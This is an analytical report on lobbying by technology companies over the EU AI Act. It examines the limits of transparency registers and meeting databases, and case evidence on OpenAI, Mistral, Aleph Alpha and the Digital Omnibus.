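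The table also suggests that the totals cover only these five firms. Marinescu's statement that companies "in this sector" have more than one Commission meeting a day is therefore easy to misread as a figure for all 733 digital organisations. The count leaves out trade associations that lobby for the same firms. This omission matters most for technical talks, because EUmatrix found that the largest tech companies tended to meet Commissioners' cabinets directly, while DIGITALEUROPE was more active with the departments.

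A meeting can also appear twice when a Commissioner and a cabinet member both attend and publish it, as LobbyFacts warns in its disclaimer. Officials can add meetings long after the two-week deadline, so a count made soon after the period it covers may be too low.

The figures also give every meeting the same weight, so a short call with a head of unit counts as much as a long discussion with a Commissioner. EUmatrix tries to correct for this by giving five points for a meeting with a Commissioner, three for a cabinet member or Director-General, two for a director and one for a head of unit. These weights are arbitrary, but they show how much a ranking can depend on whom a company meets. No weighting can show whether a meeting persuaded the official, and companies may need more meetings when they are losing an argument.

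Integrity Watch EU, a database run by Transparency International EU, fills one of the gaps in LobbyFacts by covering meetings with both the Commission and MEPs, and it updates daily. Kergueno (2025) explains in *New data, more corporate access?* that Integrity Watch counts a meeting once for every organisation present. One meeting with all five tech firms would therefore count as five, so the two databases can give different totals for the same period.

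That article found 5,813 Commission meetings between December 2024 and early April 2025, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission's term, and attributed the rise to the wider disclosure rules. The rules can't explain the whole rise, because EUmatrix counted about 4,600 meetings by Commissioners' cabinets alone in roughly the same months, and cabinets already had to publish their meetings under the old rules. The earlier period also probably included the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many meetings were cancelled.

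By 27 April 2026 Integrity Watch had listed 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024, and 500 organisations accounted for 47% of them. It had also listed 63,518 Parliament meetings since June 2024, nearly as many as in the previous five-year term. But only slightly more than half of MEPs consistently enter an organisation under its official register name, so Integrity Watch can't reliably match these meetings to register entries. Searching for a company's short name, full name and any subsidiaries gives a more complete count of its meetings with MEPs. Filtering by country can also mislead, because organisations may give a subsidiary's address as their base. Google, for example, appears in the register as an Irish organisation.

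## Estimating lobbying on the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It puts the strictest obligations on systems it calls high-risk, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement. Technology companies lobbied on the Act for years, but the Transparency Register doesn't contain enough information to work out what they spent on it. A company lists the EU laws it tries to influence but declares only one yearly sum for all its EU lobbying.

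### One yearly sum for many laws

Germany's national register uses narrower spending bands and requires companies to state what they want on each law, but it also doesn't break down spending by law. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, declared lobbying costs of €50,001 to €60,000 and half a full-time post for 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026). The four files it named were the German law implementing the AI Act, the application of the Act in general, copyright, and data protection. The AI Act's share of the spending could be anything from a small part to nearly all of it. The list of files is also unreliable, because the text under data protection repeats the text about the AI Act word for word.

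Campaigners sometimes don't distinguish between a company's total lobbying budget and its spending on one law. A graphic in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* includes Google's 2022 spending in a summary of the company's lobbying on the Act. But the EU also adopted its two big laws on online platforms that year, and Google lobbied hard on both.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a study of lobbying on the Act, links the tech industry's growing budgets to the Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI (systems like ChatGPT that have many possible uses). The timing fits poorly, because the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed strict rules for such systems in March 2023, but the €113 million total for that year comes largely from declarations covering 2022 or earlier.

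Counting the registrants that name the AI Act would show how widely it interested lobbyists, but not how hard they worked on it or what they wanted. Google, a digital rights group and a company that sent one letter would each count once. The count would miss companies that describe their work only as "digital policy". The register also makes lobbyists choose fields of interest from a fixed list, but one category Kergueno cites, "digital economy", is far too broad to isolate one law.

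Splitting a company's budget by the share of its meetings that concerned AI would not give a reliable estimate of its spending on the AI Act either, because a commissioned study or an advertising campaign on another law may cost far more than a meeting.

### The Act's timeline and the disclosure rules

Most of the lobbying on the Act took place before the current disclosure rules existed.

| Stage of the AI Act | Period | Main gaps in the records |
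|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the Commission's proposal | 2018 to April 2021 | Commission meetings below Director-General |
| Parliament and Council work out their positions | April 2021 to June 2023 | The same, plus most MEPs' meetings and nearly all contacts with national governments |
| Negotiations between the institutions | June to December 2023 | The same, though all MEPs had to publish meetings from 1 November |
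| Adoption and entry into force (August 2024) | December 2023 to December 2024 | Commission meetings below Director-General; national governments |
| Application of the Act, and the proposal to change it | From January 2025 | Commission staff below head of unit; emails; national governments |

The 2021–22 gap in the LobbyFacts archive also falls in the second stage, when the Parliament and the Council were starting work on the proposal.

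Lobbying in the first stage took place in an expert group as well as in meetings. The Commission set up the group in 2018 to write ethical guidelines for AI, and 37 of its 56 members represented the tech industry, according to SOMO. A count of lobby meetings would leave out any influence these members had inside the group.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package was before the Parliament and the member states in January 2026, and Malta had asked for more time to examine it.

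Comparisons between stages can mislead because the rules changed along the way. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) report that Meta has met far-right MEPs 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. Some of the increase is probably real, since several of the recent meetings concerned the Omnibus. But most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings until late in the previous term, so earlier contacts could easily have gone unrecorded.

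### What the AI companies did before they declared anything

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. The staff worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to Commission and Council officials that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.

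*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on document requests, made this public in June 2023. The Commission had to publish the June meeting only if one of its top officials took part, and the paper would not have appeared in any list of meetings.

The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer contained the amendment. This text was the Parliament's negotiating position, although Perrigo calls it the final text of the law, and six more months of talks followed. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to keep the strictest duties off the developers of general-purpose systems, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed. OpenAI told TIME that it had provided the paper "at the request of policymakers".

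The French company Mistral AI was founded in spring 2023 and met Roberto Viola, the Director-General of the Commission's digital department, just over two months later (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Directors-General were supposed to meet only registered lobbyists, so Mistral should have been in the EU register by that summer. But because the company was new, the first full-year figure it could declare was probably for 2024, so the register may never include a full-year figure for the period when its lobbying mattered most.

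The German register has dates for three of the AI companies:

- Aleph Alpha joined on 17 August 2023. In March 2025 the only file it named was the German law implementing the Act, as an older version of its Lobbyregister entry (2025) shows.
- OpenAI joined on 12 April 2024, four months after the political deal (Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026)).
- Mistral's German company joined on 11 August 2026 and gave no funding sources, because it had not yet completed a financial year (Lobbyregister's *Mistral* (2026)).

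These dates concern lobbying of the German parliament and government, so they do not show when the companies joined the EU register. Mistral's entry shows that a new subsidiary can start with a blank financial record even though its parent has lobbied for three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their lobbying in Europe and the United States by April 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). Any increase in their EU spending that year will probably not appear in the register until 2027.

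### Counting meetings about AI

Meeting records can at least be sorted by subject. For 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted these meetings on AI:

| | Senior Commission officials | MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings on AI | 97 | 277 |
| With companies and trade associations | 84 (87%) | 185 (67%) |
| With civil society | 12 (12%) | About 10% |

The Parliament figures come from records that the transparency project Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. The campaigners counted a meeting if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase, in any language. This method includes meetings about AI that were unrelated to the Act, and misses discussions of the Act that MEPs listed as "digital policy". The records also predate the rule that all MEPs must publish their meetings.

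*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found at least 565 meetings on the Act between MEPs and business interests, according to PYMNTS. Adding the 185 meetings to this number would be risky because the studies may overlap in early 2023 and may have selected meetings differently.

Industry's share of Commission meetings also changed with the date of the count. In December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) put it at 86%. The group's figure for the whole year, published in March 2024, was 78%. For the share to fall that far, the final count must have included at least ten more meetings with organisations outside industry than the original 13. The 78% figure is the better one to use for 2023 because it covers the whole year.

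Companies usually get more meetings than NGOs, so the AI figures should be compared with a baseline. LobbyControl cites an analysis by the news outlet Table.Media in which NGOs had 22% of meetings with Commissioners' cabinets during the 2019–2024 term. Civil society's 12% share of AI meetings is well below that, although the final count for 2023 may have been closer to 22%. The data therefore support the claim that industry had much more access than civil society on AI, and probably a bigger advantage than on most subjects.

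The meeting records also show companies reacting to events. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the month of the proposal to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Four of OpenAI's seven meetings with MEPs in 2023 took place that month.

More recent counts have the same problem of definition. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to the campaigners' analysis reported in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), but that topic is wider than the AI Act. A meeting with an AI company may also concern another law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025) describes a September 2025 meeting at which OpenAI complained to the office of the EU's competition chief about the market power of large technology companies.

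### The dispute of late 2023

National governments were decisive in the last months of the negotiations, and the EU records cover them worst. The Parliament wanted developers of general-purpose models to assess risks and disclose their use of copyrighted training data, among other obligations. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models, and in November the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

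Two small companies had unusually good access to the French and German governments. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs. Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that within a week the state had made an announcement based on what he had said.

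Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In papers obtained by LobbyControl, it insisted that the EU should regulate uses of AI but not the models, and the German government took up this argument. Neither these meetings nor the dinner in Paris had to appear in the EU's records.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies "tipped the scales". Polu's remark is good evidence that the French government listened, though Polu had some reason to exaggerate. But both governments also had their own motives. France wanted a national AI industry, and in April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because of the media coverage. Lobbying may have strengthened a position the governments would have taken anyway.

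The December deal was a compromise. It dropped most of the Parliament's obligations, but kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and added stricter duties for those trained with the most computing power. SOMO therefore overstates the result when it says that self-regulation through codes of conduct "prevailed". Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. Their reactions are consistent with successful lobbying, but also with moderate rules.

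Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The companies were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap justifies the question but does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

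### Evidence from outside the register

Lobbying documents can show what companies asked for, which budgets and meeting counts cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers on the Act from the Swedish government. In them, Microsoft asked for references to independent experts to be removed, and Meta proposed new wording for dozens of provisions in a 134-page table.

Microsoft argued in a paper dated 13 October 2023 for rules covering only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, and the campaigners conclude that Microsoft had inside information. That is plausible, but the idea was not new, since Google had called in early September for a focus on the most capable models.

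Anyone can use the published lists of meetings to decide which documents to request. Verheecke (2024), in *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, asked the Commission for its records of a 1 March 2024 meeting four days after it took place, and the request succeeded. Such requests work less well outside the Commission. MEPs do not have to answer requests about their own meetings, and a Danish ministry replied that it had met companies but had no minutes, according to The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation*.

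National registers are becoming more useful now that governments have to apply the Act. Mistral's entry in the German register names the bill it is lobbying on (Lobbyregister's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026)). In Ireland, companies file their lobbying by subject and list the officials they contacted. One OpenAI return records two virtual meetings (Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*). Irish documents released on request also show a dinner in Galway in September 2024 and a formal meeting that October, when OpenAI wanted to know how Ireland would enforce the Act (The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025)).

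### From access to influence

Attendance lists are the best evidence of access to the Commission before the Digital Omnibus. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at the Commission's five "reality check" workshops. The people the Act is meant to protect had very little representation when the Commission collected its evidence, although a workshop on costs would naturally include many companies, since they know best what the rules cost them.

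To show influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Omnibus with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, and found that the Commission had adopted several key demands. This comparison can show overlap but not its cause. Others were also pressing for change. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the Act in September 2024, and the US government was attacking EU digital rules. A stronger test would also count the demands that the Commission rejected and check whether it changed its position after hearing from the companies.

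There is some evidence that the Commission changed its mind. In October 2025 it was still saying it was not considering a pause in applying the Act, as Kroet reported, but the package it proposed the next month included delays. The timing cannot show whether companies, Washington or the Commission's own doubts caused the change.

OpenAI says it supports the EU's goal of safe AI and that it gave officials information they had asked for. Google says it welcomes "proportional, risk-based regulations such as the EU AI Act". Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that rules should follow the risk of each application, since the same model can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Critics reply that this approach would place few obligations on developers, who know most about how a model works. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from several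 large technology companies, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money.

The companies also did not get everything they wanted from the Omnibus. Meta wrote in a paper for Ireland's Council presidency that the package "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.
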